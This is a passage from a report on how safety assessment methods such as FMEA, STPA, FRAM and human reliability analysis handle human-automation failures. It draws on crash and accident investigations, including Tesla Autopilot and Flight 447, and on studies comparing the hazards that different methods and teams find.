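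The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) found a similar problem among ordinary drivers using Tesla's Autopilot, which keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead while the driver supervises. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) covers 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. Investigators set aside 489, for instance because data were missing or another driver was at fault. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. The agency concluded that Autopilot encouraged confidence by doing so much of the driving, while its checks on the driver were too weak. These figures do not show whether people crash more often with Autopilot than without it.

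Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 and sent them a software update with stronger driver warnings. In April 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes after the update and notes that owners had to opt in to part of it and could easily reverse that choice. Fortune (2024) reported that investigators could find no difference between the warnings before and after the recall. By January 2026, 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 cars had the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). The outcome of the inquiry was still unclear in late 2026.

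NHTSA is also investigating Tesla's more capable Full Self-Driving system, which can change lanes and obey traffic signals but still requires an attentive driver. One investigation, opened in October 2025, concerns more than 50 reports of traffic violations and a series of crashes. In September 2026, a member of Congress asked the government to act on videos of Tesla drivers who appeared to be asleep. *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that NBC News had found 43 such videos, 17 of them from that year. The videos show that some drivers still misuse the systems, but they don't show how many drivers do.

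Adding a camera that watches the driver is an obvious remedy that introduces its own assumptions about how the driver will behave. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines two crashes in 2024 in which Fords using the BlueCruise system hit stationary cars and killed three people. In San Antonio, Texas, the driver was looking at the car's central screen. The monitoring system gave its first alert only after five continuous seconds of looking away, and even a brief glance at the road restarted the count.

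In the last five seconds, the driver looked at the road three times, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. Each glance restarted the count but was too short for him to notice the stopped car. He had looked away for between 14 and 20 of the last 30 seconds and had received two alerts. An FMEA of the camera would include a blocked lens or a lost signal, but here the camera worked and correctly detected each glance. The mistake was treating a glance as attention. Designers can address this problem before release, since the European car-testing programme Euro NCAP already requires systems to detect repeated glances away for a car to get its top safety rating.

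### Confusion about what mode the automation is in

Many automated systems respond differently to the same action depending on their mode. If the operator is wrong about the mode, a sensible action can be dangerous.

In January 1992, an Airbus A320 hit a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. Its autopilot could follow either a chosen descent angle or a chosen vertical speed, and pilots set both with the same knob. French investigators thought the crew had probably intended a descent angle of 3.3 degrees but entered it while the autopilot was in vertical-speed mode, where the same digits meant 3,300 feet per minute, about four times the intended rate of descent.

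A driver can also be confused about whether automation is on. In 111 of the 467 Tesla crashes that NHTSA analysed, the car left the road after the driver had accidentally switched off Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers. Cruise control can stay on after Autosteer stops, so the car may keep its speed and give the driver little sign that Autosteer is off. Tesla's recall was partly meant to reduce this confusion.

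Even after a crash, people may disagree about whether the human or the automation was in control. The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026) describes a June 2026 crash in Katy, Texas, in which a Tesla hit a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. The driver told the sheriff's office that an automated driving system was engaged. Tesla's head of self-driving said the driver had overridden it by fully pressing the accelerator, and that the car reached 73 mph. NHTSA opened an investigation. Both accounts could be true if the driver did not realise what pressing the pedal would do, but the published facts don't settle the matter.

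A functional hazard assessment (FHA) tends to miss mode confusion because it starts from a function that fails. At Strasbourg, the autopilot did what its mode required. Autosteer is meant to switch off when the driver takes over, so an analyst might list the switch-off as a safeguard against bad steering and never consider that a driver could take over by accident.

The number of modes also grows quickly as functions are added. A car with three functions that can each be on or off has eight modes and 56 possible changes from one mode to another, but an analyst who checks each function separately considers only three pairs of states.

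### Sudden return of control

Automation often hands back control because conditions have become too difficult for it. The person then has to take over in those conditions, possibly after hours with little to do.

Air France Flight 447 was cruising over the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 when ice crystals blocked the probes that measured its airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the Airbus A330 climbed about 3,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. The 2012 final report by the BEA, France's accident investigation bureau, found that the airspeed readings had become valid again within about a minute and that the crew never recognised the stall.

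The pilots had not practised flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed readings. The stall warning was also confusing. It stopped when the measured speed became so low that the system treated the data as invalid, and it could start again when the pilot correctly lowered the nose. Like the 737 MAX crews, the pilots had to make sense of several signals at once.

The ice that blocked the probes and disconnected the autopilot also took away the pilots' airspeed readings and some of the aircraft's automatic protection against stalling. In an FMEA, the row for blocked probes might read only "autopilot disconnects, crew fly manually", which sounds safe. The analyst has to consider the pilots' task with all these changes together, because their normal skill at flying by hand is a poor guide to how they would cope.

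EASA had confirmed a rating of "major" for this kind of probe failure before the accident. Other crews had lost their airspeed readings in similar conditions and kept control, which was some evidence for the lower rating. But safety depended on almost every crew coping, and a few successful flights could not show that they would.

Time also matters because a sudden, unexpected event typically disrupts a pilot's thinking for about 20 seconds, according to *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*. On Flight 447, the continuous stall warning began about 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. If the pilots were startled for 20 seconds, they would have lost nearly half the time available to prevent the stall. The European research project behind the requirements is testing an AI assistant that directs a startled pilot to the most useful instruments. The assistant could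 help, but the pilot would also have to understand it during the emergency.

The machine may also fail to detect when it needs to hand over control. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) concerns Full Self-Driving's ability to detect when poor visibility has impaired it and to warn the driver. In March 2026, the agency escalated its investigation to cover 3.2 million cars. An assessment that assumes a ten-second warning would be of little use if the system could not detect when to give it.

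### Loss of skill

People can lose skills they no longer practise. Assessors may rely on them to take over when the automation fails, based on how well they did the job before it was automated.

A study of colonoscopy provides some evidence of this. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel, including adenomas, which can become cancer. AI systems can mark possible growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after they introduced such a system in late 2021. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648).

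The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. A drop of six percentage points would be serious if AI caused it, since doctors would be missing growths they would previously have found in about 1 of every 17 patients. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop, as its 95% confidence interval ran from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

But the researchers did not randomly assign some doctors to work with AI and others to work without it, so something else could have changed between the two periods. The centres became much busier, performing 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI, and hurried doctors may find fewer growths. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They might instead have become used to waiting for the marks on the screen, a habit that could disappear more quickly. The study did not measure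 whether patients later developed cancer.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an experiment with a stronger design, but it concerns learning a skill, not losing one. Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant did not finish significantly faster, and they averaged 50% on a later quiz, compared with 67% for the others. The assistant used a 2024 model. A more capable assistant might save more time, but could also leave the developer with even less to work out.

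Risk assessments tend to miss this kind of failure because they describe the operator at one point in time. A fault tree does not represent a probability that rises month by month. An analyst can enter a higher probability of operator error, but has to know how much skill people will lose and how often they will need it. In the colonoscopy example, the loss of skill would matter little if the AI always worked, but much more at a clinic that used the AI only on some days.

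### Changed use

People adapt equipment to their work. They may skip a slow step or use a tool for something its designers did not intend. Many of these changes are reasonable responses to poor design, and some make the work safer.

Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues documented such shortcuts in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (2008). Nurses were supposed to scan the barcodes on the patient's wristband and the medicine so that a computer could check that they matched. The researchers found 15 kinds of workaround and 31 causes, including wristbands that would not scan and medicines without barcodes. Some nurses kept copies of patients' barcodes on carts or door frames. Nurses overrode the system's alerts for 10.3% of the medicines they recorded.

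An FMEA of the scanner would cover a failed scan. It might also list "nurse scans the wrong patient", with the computer's alert as the safeguard. But if the nurse takes a shortcut and scans a copy of the right barcode beside the wrong bed, the computer will report a match instead of alerting the nurse, and it will record the check as done.

Drivers also use automation outside its intended conditions. In 145 of the 467 Tesla crashes, the car left the road where grip was poor, such as on a wet surface. NHTSA says this was outside Tesla's recommendations for using the system. It also identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of Autopilot apparently played a part. A risk assessment can miss such misuse if the manufacturer defines the intended use narrowly and assesses only that. Tesla's cars let drivers turn on Autopilot even in conditions where the company advised against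 it.

General-purpose AI makes the boundary of an assessment harder to draw, because people can use a chatbot for almost anything. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems. Some consulted one of three AI models, and a control group used whatever they normally would at home. The models alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the control group.

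People did worse partly because they left out important details or did not pick out the right suggestion from the model's answer. The models date from 2024, and current ones may be better at asking for missing information. Even so, the gap between 94.9% and 34.5% shows that a developer who tests only the model can have good evidence that it knows the answers without learning much about whether patients would get them.

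### Can interaction-based methods find all six?

Supporters of interaction-based methods can fairly reply that these methods can represent all of these failures. In STPA, the Uber operator's failure to brake for a pedestrian in the car's path is an unsafe control action, and the analyst can also record her belief that the software would cope. France and Thomas have used their extension of STPA to analyse the pilots' actions on Flight 447. A FRAM network can include a nurse who copies barcodes because wristbands often fail to scan.

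An analyst can record almost any failure in almost any method once somebody has thought of it. An FMEA table, for example, can include "operator stops paying attention after 70 uneventful trips". The useful difference between methods is how strongly they prompt the analyst to think of such failures.

France and Thomas's extension includes questions about the operator's beliefs, which are well suited to finding mode confusion. These questions should also help find automation bias, provided the analyst doesn't assume the operator will check every recommendation. STPA also prompts questions about a sudden return of control, since a command can come too late, and its worst-case approach makes it harder to dismiss inattention at the start of the analysis.

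The prompts are less likely to reveal loss of skill or changes in how people use the system. STPA's four types of unsafe control action fit decisions that take seconds or minutes better than changes that take months. Its diagram tends to show the official procedure, in which the nurse scans the wristband. FRAM is more likely to reveal existing shortcuts, because it starts from everyday work. It can't show which new shortcuts people will invent, although the reasons for old ones offer some clues. For example, a ward with unreliable wristbands will probably have trouble with any system that requires a scan.

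Ziakkas, Bokas and Henneberry (2026), in *The Role of Safety Management Systems (SMS)*, argue that aviation organisations should look for hazards beyond equipment failures and broken procedures, including mismatches between what an AI is doing and what its operator thinks it is doing, and operators becoming less vigilant when a system seems reliable. Adding these topics to a checklist would take little effort and would help with any of the methods. However, the paper is conceptual and does not test whether teams using such a list find more hazards.

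Nobody can know some things about a system until people have used it. Before Autopilot went on sale, Tesla could not have known how many drivers would fall asleep with it on or use it on wet roads. The Polish doctors had to work with AI for three months before they could measure how well they performed without it afterwards. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* reports that the introduction of cockpits with electronic displays initially led to a series of automation-related accidents, and expresses doubt that learning from experience can keep pace with AI.

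Companies can exaggerate this uncertainty, however. They can easily predict that some people will stop paying attention, even if it is difficult to predict exactly how many. Uber could have known before the Tempe crash that its operators might look away. The psychologist Norman Mackworth showed in 1948 that people watching for rare signals begin to miss more of them within half an hour, and in 2017 the NTSB published its report on a fatal 2016 crash in Florida involving Autopilot.

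Manufacturers will not necessarily learn what an assessment missed once the system is in use, either. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash almost two weeks later, from a post on an online forum. The NTSB reports that Tesla accounted for about 85% of the crashes that manufacturers reported to NHTSA for this type of system between July 2021 and December 2025. Other manufacturers are probably missing crashes, because Tesla's cars send the company much more crash information than many others do. The figure therefore does not show that Tesla's system is the most dangerous.

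Even good records can be hard to interpret. Ziakkas and colleagues suggest tracking how often people override an AI. If pilots override it in 8% of cases one year and 3% the next, the AI may have improved or the pilots may have stopped checking its output. To tell which, somebody also has to find out how often the AI was wrong.

For each failure, the table lists the method judged most likely to prompt an analyst to find it and the evidence a team would still need.

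| Failure | Method most likely to reveal it | Evidence still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | STPA with questions about the operator's beliefs | How often people correct realistic wrong advice, and how they perform with no advice |
| Inattention | STPA, treating a missing response as an unsafe action | Where operators look after weeks of uneventful use |
| Mode confusion | STPA with questions about the operator's beliefs | Whether users know the current mode, especially after changing it by accident |
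| Sudden return of control | STPA, followed by a simulator test | How unprepared operators respond when all the accompanying alerts and faults are present |
| Loss of skill | FRAM, repeated as the work changes | Unaided performance before and after introduction, with a comparison group |
| Changed use | FRAM based on watching people work | Records of real use, including use outside the intended conditions |

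## Do different teams and methods find the same hazards, and are they the right ones?

A method that should prompt the right questions can still produce a poor list of hazards. Researchers can check whether the list agrees with another team's, what share of the known hazards it contains (recall), and how well it matches later accidents and incidents (accuracy), which is the hardest of the three to measure.

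Teams can agree closely with each other and still have low recall, which is the share of a system's hazards that a team finds. Suppose a system has 100 hazards and two teams each find the same 30. They agree perfectly, but their recall is only 30%. If each team instead found 60 hazards, with 36 in common, they would agree on fewer than half of the 84 they found between them, but each team's recall would be 60%.

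In practice, nobody knows the total number of hazards, because a complete list would have to include the ones nobody has thought of. Researchers therefore measure recall against a substitute, such as the combined list from all the teams in a study. Hazards that every team missed aren't on that list, so they don't lower any team's measured recall.

Incident records are a more independent check, but they are incomplete too. They can't show whether an analyst was right to list a hazard that engineers removed before release, or one that very rarely causes accidents. For example, if a hazard causes one accident in a billion flight hours, a fleet that flies a million hours a year will have that accident about once in 1,000 years.

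### Two hospital teams and one process

In 2009, two teams of staff from the same English hospital trust separately carried out an FMEA on the use of two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. Both teams divided the work into the same five main steps, from starting the drug to stopping or continuing it, and each listed 50 possible failures. Only 17 failures were on both lists. The teams also gave the failures very different risk scores, so they would have fixed different things first.

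The two teams listed 83 different failures between them (50 + 50 − 17), so each found about 60% of the combined list. The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many failures neither team found. Each team found 17 of the other's 50, or 34%. If each also found 34% of all the failures that existed, the total would be about 147 (50 / 0.34), including about 64 that neither team found.

This estimate assumes that the teams worked independently and that every failure was equally easy to find. Some failures are easier to think of than others, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. But the teams came from two different hospitals, so some of their disagreement may reflect differences in how the hospitals worked.

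Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, compared the teams' findings with incidents that staff had reported over the previous three years. Of 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of a kind the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine were missed doses, and in the remaining two a doctor had prescribed the drug by the wrong route. Neither team had listed missed doses, the most commonly reported problem with these drugs.

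These incidents had already happened, so this was an easier test than predicting future ones. The teams also expected most failures to recur at least once a month, while the people who reported similar incidents expected them about once a year. Hospital staff don't report every mistake, so the teams were not necessarily too pessimistic. The missed doses are clearer evidence of a gap, because under-reporting can't explain why a team left out something that staff did report.

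### Fault trees, FMEA and STPA on the same designs

The hospital teams used the same method. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared three methods: fault trees, FMEA and STPA. The researchers randomly divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups. Each group used each method once, on a different system each time: a train door controller, anti-lock brakes, and the equipment that warns pilots of a possible collision with another aircraft. The students had two hours of training in each method and then two hours to list the software's safety requirements.

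| Method | Average share of all requirements listed | Average share of requirement types covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner conclude that STPA was the most thorough method but took the longest. The groups using STPA used nearly all of the two hours allowed, so they might have found more with extra time. They listed roughly 10% more requirements per minute than the groups using FMEA, so their longer sessions are not evidence that STPA was inefficient.

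The shares of requirements in the table add up to 100%, so either no two groups found the same requirement, or Abdulkhaleq and Wagner counted a shared requirement once for each group that found it. Either way, the shares show which method produced the longest lists, but not what proportion of the important requirements each method found, because nobody had an independent list to compare them with. The categories used to count types of requirement came partly from a book by Leveson, which may have favoured STPA, her own method.

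The experiment had only nine sessions, and no two groups used the same method on the same system. It therefore could not show how much two groups using STPA would have disagreed with each other, which is a serious gap given the hospital result.

Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, found less difference between methods. They studied a car system that warns the driver about an obstacle and brakes if the driver does not respond. One researcher had already analysed it with STPA. A colleague with long industrial experience then applied FMEA without looking at the earlier results. The two analyses took about the same time.

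The analysts found 30 hazards between them, 11 with both methods, 11 with STPA alone and eight with FMEA alone. The hazards found only with STPA included some ways the car could brake unnecessarily. FMEA alone revealed that the driver might be unable to switch from automatic to manual braking, which had the joint highest risk priority number in the analysis.

The eight hazards that only FMEA revealed count against the claim that STPA finds everything the older methods find and more. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), a paper on a robot for breast screening, says that people often hold this view. Missing the manual braking problem could plausibly be the analyst's mistake rather than a flaw in STPA, since STPA includes checking what happens when a command has no effect, but a manufacturer has to rely on what its analysts actually find.

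Neither analysis found a hazard that Sulaman and colleagues classed as human error. They suggest this may be because the system involves little human input. However, the driver has to respond to the warning and can also intervene during automatic braking, which switches off the collision avoidance system for that emergency. A driver who expected the car to keep helping might then brake too gently, an example of mode confusion.

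Each method had only one analyst, so the differences in results could come from the analysts rather than the methods. Deciding whether two entries describe the same hazard also takes judgement. When the FMEA analyst checked the first comparison of the lists, he found a match that his colleague had missed.

More recent comparisons have mostly examined the methods' features. *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025) rates FMEA, FHA and a newer method on eight capabilities, such as ranking risks and tracing a failure through a design. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* favors STPA over FHA, based on their procedures and how they handle interactions between systems. Such comparisons can help an engineer choose a suitable method, but they can't show that the engineer's team would find more hazards with it.

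### Predicting how nuclear crews will perform

Researchers can test human reliability analysis (HRA) more directly, because they can watch real operators handle a simulated emergency. In the International HRA Empirical Study, teams of analysts used different methods to predict how 14 licensed nuclear power plant crews would perform in emergencies in the Halden simulator in Norway. The analysts made their predictions without knowing the crews' results, and an independent group then compared the two.

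One part of the study, according to the NRC, covered nine actions that crews must take when a tube bursts in a steam generator. Another covered four actions after the plant loses the water supply to its steam generators. Boring, Forester and colleagues write in *Lessons learned on benchmarking from the international human reliability analysis empirical study* that the study emphasized comparing methods with data, while earlier studies compared methods with each other. This matters because several methods could agree and all be wrong about the crews.

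*Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* puts the spread of the calculated and experimental results at "close to three digits", or a factor of nearly 1,000. The predicted error rates were too low in one scenario and too high in another, so analysts could not correct them all by the same amount.

A spread this large could change the outcome of an assessment. In the earlier fault tree example, the automation gave a wrong command once in 100,000 hours. A factor of 1,000 is the difference between an operator who misses 1 wrong command in 1,000 and one who misses them all, so the rate of uncorrected commands could be anywhere from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵ per hour. The design would easily meet the limit for a hazardous condition at the lower rate, but would only just meet the limit for a major condition at the higher one.

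Fourteen crews are too few to test a small error probability directly. If crews fail at an action 3 times in 1,000, all 14 will succeed 96% of the time. If all 14 do succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 19%, at the 95% confidence level. The comparison is more informative about actions that several crews got wrong, and about whether the analysts correctly identified what would make an action difficult.

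The results also depended heavily on the analysts' knowledge and experience, because the methods' guidance was not clear enough. *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) reports a further test with crews on an American nuclear plant's simulator. *Assessment of HRA method predictions against operating crew performance* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2019) draws on both studies and compares teams that used the same method. Such comparisons help a plant decide whether it needs a different method or clearer instructions for the one it has.

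### The FAA's evaluation of STPA

*Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes an FAA-sponsored test of whether STPA can find hazards that ordinary aircraft assessments miss. The project involved about 20 experts from the FAA, EASA, NASA, Brazil's aviation regulator and the International Civil Aviation Organization.

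The experts, more than 80% of whom had worked in aircraft certification and safety assessment, learned STPA and applied it to real systems that had already been through the standard assessment. They compared their results with problems that had arisen in service, which neither they nor the original assessors had known about. Thomas and Van Houdt report that the experts found real flaws in design, requirements, operations and human interactions that the original teams had overlooked.

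Withholding the later events was a good precaution, because knowing about an accident makes its causes much easier to find. The comparison still favoured STPA because each system had a problem in service that the standard assessment had missed. On that problem, STPA could only do as well or better. A fairer test would also have given some of the experts an older method and the same amount of time. Thomas and Van Houdt do not count the flaws the experts found, the flaws they missed, or the concerns that turned out not to matter.

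Most of the published results come from a survey at the end of the project. On every question, more than two-thirds of those who answered agreed. The experts were unanimous that STPA is a stronger way to identify assumptions about people and automation. They also thought that regulators and manufacturers would benefit from using it. About 70 FAA staff had been similarly favourable after earlier training courses. People who have just learned a method may be inclined to think well of it, but these people also knew the current process and its problems.

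Most of the experts thought STPA would catch the 737 MAX's automation and human factors problems more reliably than current practice. They already knew how the aircraft had crashed, and the project had included long discussions of its flaws, though some respondents had missed part of them. Someone who knows that one bad sensor could trigger MCAS repeatedly can easily see where an STPA should have raised that possibility, but it is much harder to say whether a Boeing team using STPA in 2016 would have raised it.

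John Thomas co-wrote the STPA handbook with Leveson, and John Van Houdt was one of the project's two FAA sponsors. Sulaman and colleagues had complained in 2017 that people involved in developing STPA ran the earlier comparisons with methods such as FMEA. Thomas and Van Houdt acknowledge that their project was small, did not cover a full certification, and did not produce official agency positions. They also say that teams usually need an experienced facilitator to succeed with STPA, so a company new to it might do worse than these experts.

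An older case in their report comes closer to a true prediction. In 2014, engineers at Rolls-Royce applied STPA to an engine control system that had already passed the standard reviews and two years of flight testing. They found 30 additional causes of unsafe behaviour, which led to several design changes. Regulators approved similar systems on other aircraft without STPA. The control system in one of these aircraft later shut down both engines unexpectedly on two occasions, in the way the 2014 analysis had predicted.

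This is good evidence that STPA can find a real hazard years before it causes an incident, but it does not show how often STPA does so. The later systems had the same purpose as the one the engineers analysed but were not identical to it, so somebody had to judge that the events matched the prediction. The other predictions in the analysis also need checking before anyone can calculate a success rate.

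Thomas and Van Houdt summarise another comparison, in which separate expert teams applied FHA and STPA to an uncrewed aircraft that detects and avoids other traffic. FHA did not cover five of nine types of unsafe coordination, which accounted for about 45% of the known scenarios. Within the other four types, it missed 55% of the scenarios that STPA had found. These figures suggest that FHA found only about a quarter of the scenarios (0.55 × 0.45 ≈ 0.25). But the researchers judged FHA against scenarios supplied by STPA, so the comparison does not measure what STPA missed.

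Thomas and Van Houdt list 60 evaluations and uses of STPA in aviation, and none of their summaries mentions a hazard that STPA missed and an older method found. Sulaman and colleagues reported eight such hazards, which suggests that their absence from the list reflects which results people look for or publish. Reports also differ on whether STPA saves time. The defence company L3Harris found relevant hazards six times faster with it, while the Stuttgart students took longer and the two car analysts spent about the same time.

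*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) cites a similar success in a pilot study at Google, where two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in the company's software. If Google had done the analysis earlier, it could probably have prevented at least four major incidents. As with the MAX, this is a judgement about how people would have responded to a warning they never received.

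### Using more than one team or method

The studies support making more than one list. In the hospital study, the second team's FMEA raised the number of possible failures identified from 50 to 83. In the car study, adding FMEA to STPA raised the number of hazards identified from 22 to 30.

It is less clear whether a second method is better than a second team. Sulaman and colleagues changed the method and the analyst together, so another analyst using STPA might have added just as many hazards. The two car analysts used different methods and shared 37% of their combined list, while the two hospital teams used the same method and shared only 20%. The studies covered very different subjects, so this doesn't show that the team matters more than the method, but it also doesn't support the idea that two teams will agree because they follow the same procedure.

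Researchers could separate the effect of the team from the effect of the method by giving one design to four teams and asking two to use FMEA and two to use STPA. If the two FMEA teams' hazard lists differed from each other at least as much as they differed from the STPA lists, a company might gain as much from a second team as from a second method. None of the hazard-finding studies described here did this.

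For now, it seems sensible to have different teams use different methods and finish their hazard lists before they see each other's. They should then keep any hazard that only one team found unless they have a reason to reject it. If the hospital teams had kept only the failures they agreed on, they would have discarded 66 of the 83.

Extra teams help less when they all overlook the same hazards. Both hospital teams left out missed doses, and a third team of similar staff might well have done the same. Searching the hospitals' own incident reports would have revealed the problem. For a new system, the nearest equivalent is the incident record of older systems that do a similar job, although it won't include hazards that the new technology creates.

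A second analysis also takes time that many organisations lack. An FMEA in a hospital typically takes about 96 hours of staff time, such as eight people attending eight 90-minute meetings. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* reports that staff in children's and adolescents' hospital care proposed 19 topics for assessment over six months but completed only eight. Lack of time prevented seven of the others. Using two teams is still possible. Anjalee, Rutter and Samaranayake (2021), in *Application of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to improve medication safety*, had two independent teams of pharmacists analyse how a Sri Lankan teaching hospital dispensed medicines.

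An option that takes less work is to ask other people to review a finished list. Shebl and colleagues sent the teams' work to 56 hospital staff who had not taken part. Only three replied, but one of them, a senior doctor, noticed that the teams had left out checking for allergies and recording the patient's age and weight.

Finally, a company that uses several methods may struggle to combine the results. Engineers at the helicopter manufacturer Bell intended to add their STPA findings to their standard analyses. According to Thomas and Van Houdt, some of the unsafe behaviours did not fit, because methods such as FHA recognise only certain kinds of cause. A company that keeps only what fits the standard worksheet could lose the hazards it used STPA to find.

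## Have reviews before deployment reduced accidents in aviation?

Regulators require a safety assessment for every airliner, so researchers have almost no chance to compare similar aircraft with and without one. The effect of a review is also hard to isolate by comparing accident rates before and after it became compulsory, because new rules mostly apply to new designs, which also have better engines, displays and warning systems. Some manufacturers may also have carried out such reviews before they were required.

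### How many flights a comparison would need

Even a perfect comparison would be difficult because accidents are rare. Suppose two groups of aircraft make the same number of flights, and reviews halve the rate of fatal accidents in one group. To have an 80% chance of detecting the reduction with a standard statistical test, researchers would need enough flights to expect about 46 fatal accidents in the group without reviews and 23 in the group with them.

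The expected counts, 46 and 23, differ by 23 accidents. Because the counts vary by chance, this difference has a standard deviation of √(46 + 23) ≈ 8.3, so the expected difference is about 2.8 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of finding a result significant at the 5% level, researchers need an expected difference of 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard deviations. These counts are therefore just large enough to give them that chance.

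The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), reports an average of one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights for 2021 to 2025. At that rate, 46 accidents would take about 258 million flights in each group. Airlines made 38.7 million flights in 2025, so each group would need almost seven years of worldwide traffic. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft of a single type, each making 1,500 flights a year, would take 172 years to make that many flights.

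A larger effect would take fewer accidents to detect. If reviews prevented nine fatal accidents in ten, about ten accidents in the group without reviews would be enough. But design assessments address only some of the causes of accidents. If aircraft systems still caused about a tenth of severe accidents, as British regulators estimated in the 1960s, and reviews halved those, the overall rate would fall by only 5%. Detecting that would take about 6,000 fatal accidents in each group, or almost 900 years of world traffic. If researchers counted only the accidents that aircraft systems caused, it would still take about 67 years of world traffic for each group, because these accidents would be ten times rarer.

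Recent annual figures also differ by source. ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, reports in *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation's progress and its most urgent challenge* that fatal accidents fell from 10 in 2024 to 4 in 2025. IATA, which covers a different set of flights, reports a rise from 7 to 8. Even ICAO's figures are weak evidence of an improvement, because a split at least as uneven as 10 to 4 would occur by chance about 18% of the time if the risk had not changed.

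Researchers could also count accidents in which nobody died. IATA recorded 51 accidents of all kinds in 2025, about one per 760,000 flights, so world traffic would produce 46 in less than a year. But the most common kinds were tail strikes, landing gear problems, aircraft leaving the runway and damage on the ground. A review could prevent a rare catastrophic failure without changing the number of tail strikes.

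### Newer airliners crash less often

Airbus divides jet airliners into four generations by technology. The third, from 1980, has electronic displays and computers that help with navigation. The fourth, from 1988, has electronic flight controls that can stop pilots from putting the aircraft into a dangerous state, such as a stall. *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958* (Airbus, 2026) puts the fatal accident rate over the last ten years at 0.14 per million flights for the third generation and 0.04 for the fourth.

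Airbus has an interest in this result, because its aircraft made 79% of fourth-generation flights in 2025. It counts the Boeing 737 MAX as third generation, although the MAX entered service in 2017. It also leaves out the June 2025 crash of an Air India Boeing 787, which killed 260 people, because investigators have not yet established the cause. But these choices do not explain the difference. Fourth-generation aircraft made well over 100 million flights during the decade, so adding the Air India crash and both MAX crashes would raise their rate by less than 0.03 per million flights.

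The types of accident that became rarer suggest that technology made a difference. The third generation of aircraft introduced better navigation displays and warnings of high ground, and its fatal accident rate for flying into the ground under control was 87% lower than the second generation's. The rate for loss of control was 91% lower in the fourth generation than in the third, while the rate for leaving the runway was 60% lower. Better training alone would not easily explain why loss of control fell so much further.

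But these percentages are based on averages since 1958, so the older generations' figures include decades when air traffic control and training were worse. The ten-year rates avoid that problem, although different airlines may fly the two generations, and third-generation aircraft are older on average.

None of this shows how much the reviews helped, since both generations went through safety assessments. The effects of technology and review are also hard to separate in principle. Electronic flight controls can prevent a stall, but a fault in them could crash the aircraft. If engineers found and fixed such a fault during a safety assessment, the lives saved would appear in the statistics as a benefit of the technology.

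European regulators in the 2000s, and the FAA in 2013, adopted a rule that cockpit equipment must let trained crews do their tasks safely and, as far as practicable, manage their own mistakes. The accident record cannot yet show whether the rule has worked. At a rate of 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights, 46 accidents would take more than a billion flights. Fourth-generation jets have made about 293 million since 1988, according to Airbus' *Accident Rates*, and many of those jets were designed before the rule existed.

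### Testing a collision warning before release

Engineers can get better evidence about a single system by simulating the same situation with and without it. They did this for the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which warns pilots when another aircraft is dangerously close. After a collision over Cerritos, California, in 1986, Congress required US airliners with more than 30 seats to carry TCAS by the end of 1993.

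TCAS, as described in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007), tracks nearby aircraft through their radio transponders. If it calculates that a collision could occur within about 15 to 35 seconds, depending on altitude, it issues a "resolution advisory" to climb or descend. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units exchange data so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. The pilots fly the manoeuvre themselves, and the designers assumed they would begin within five seconds and reach a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute.

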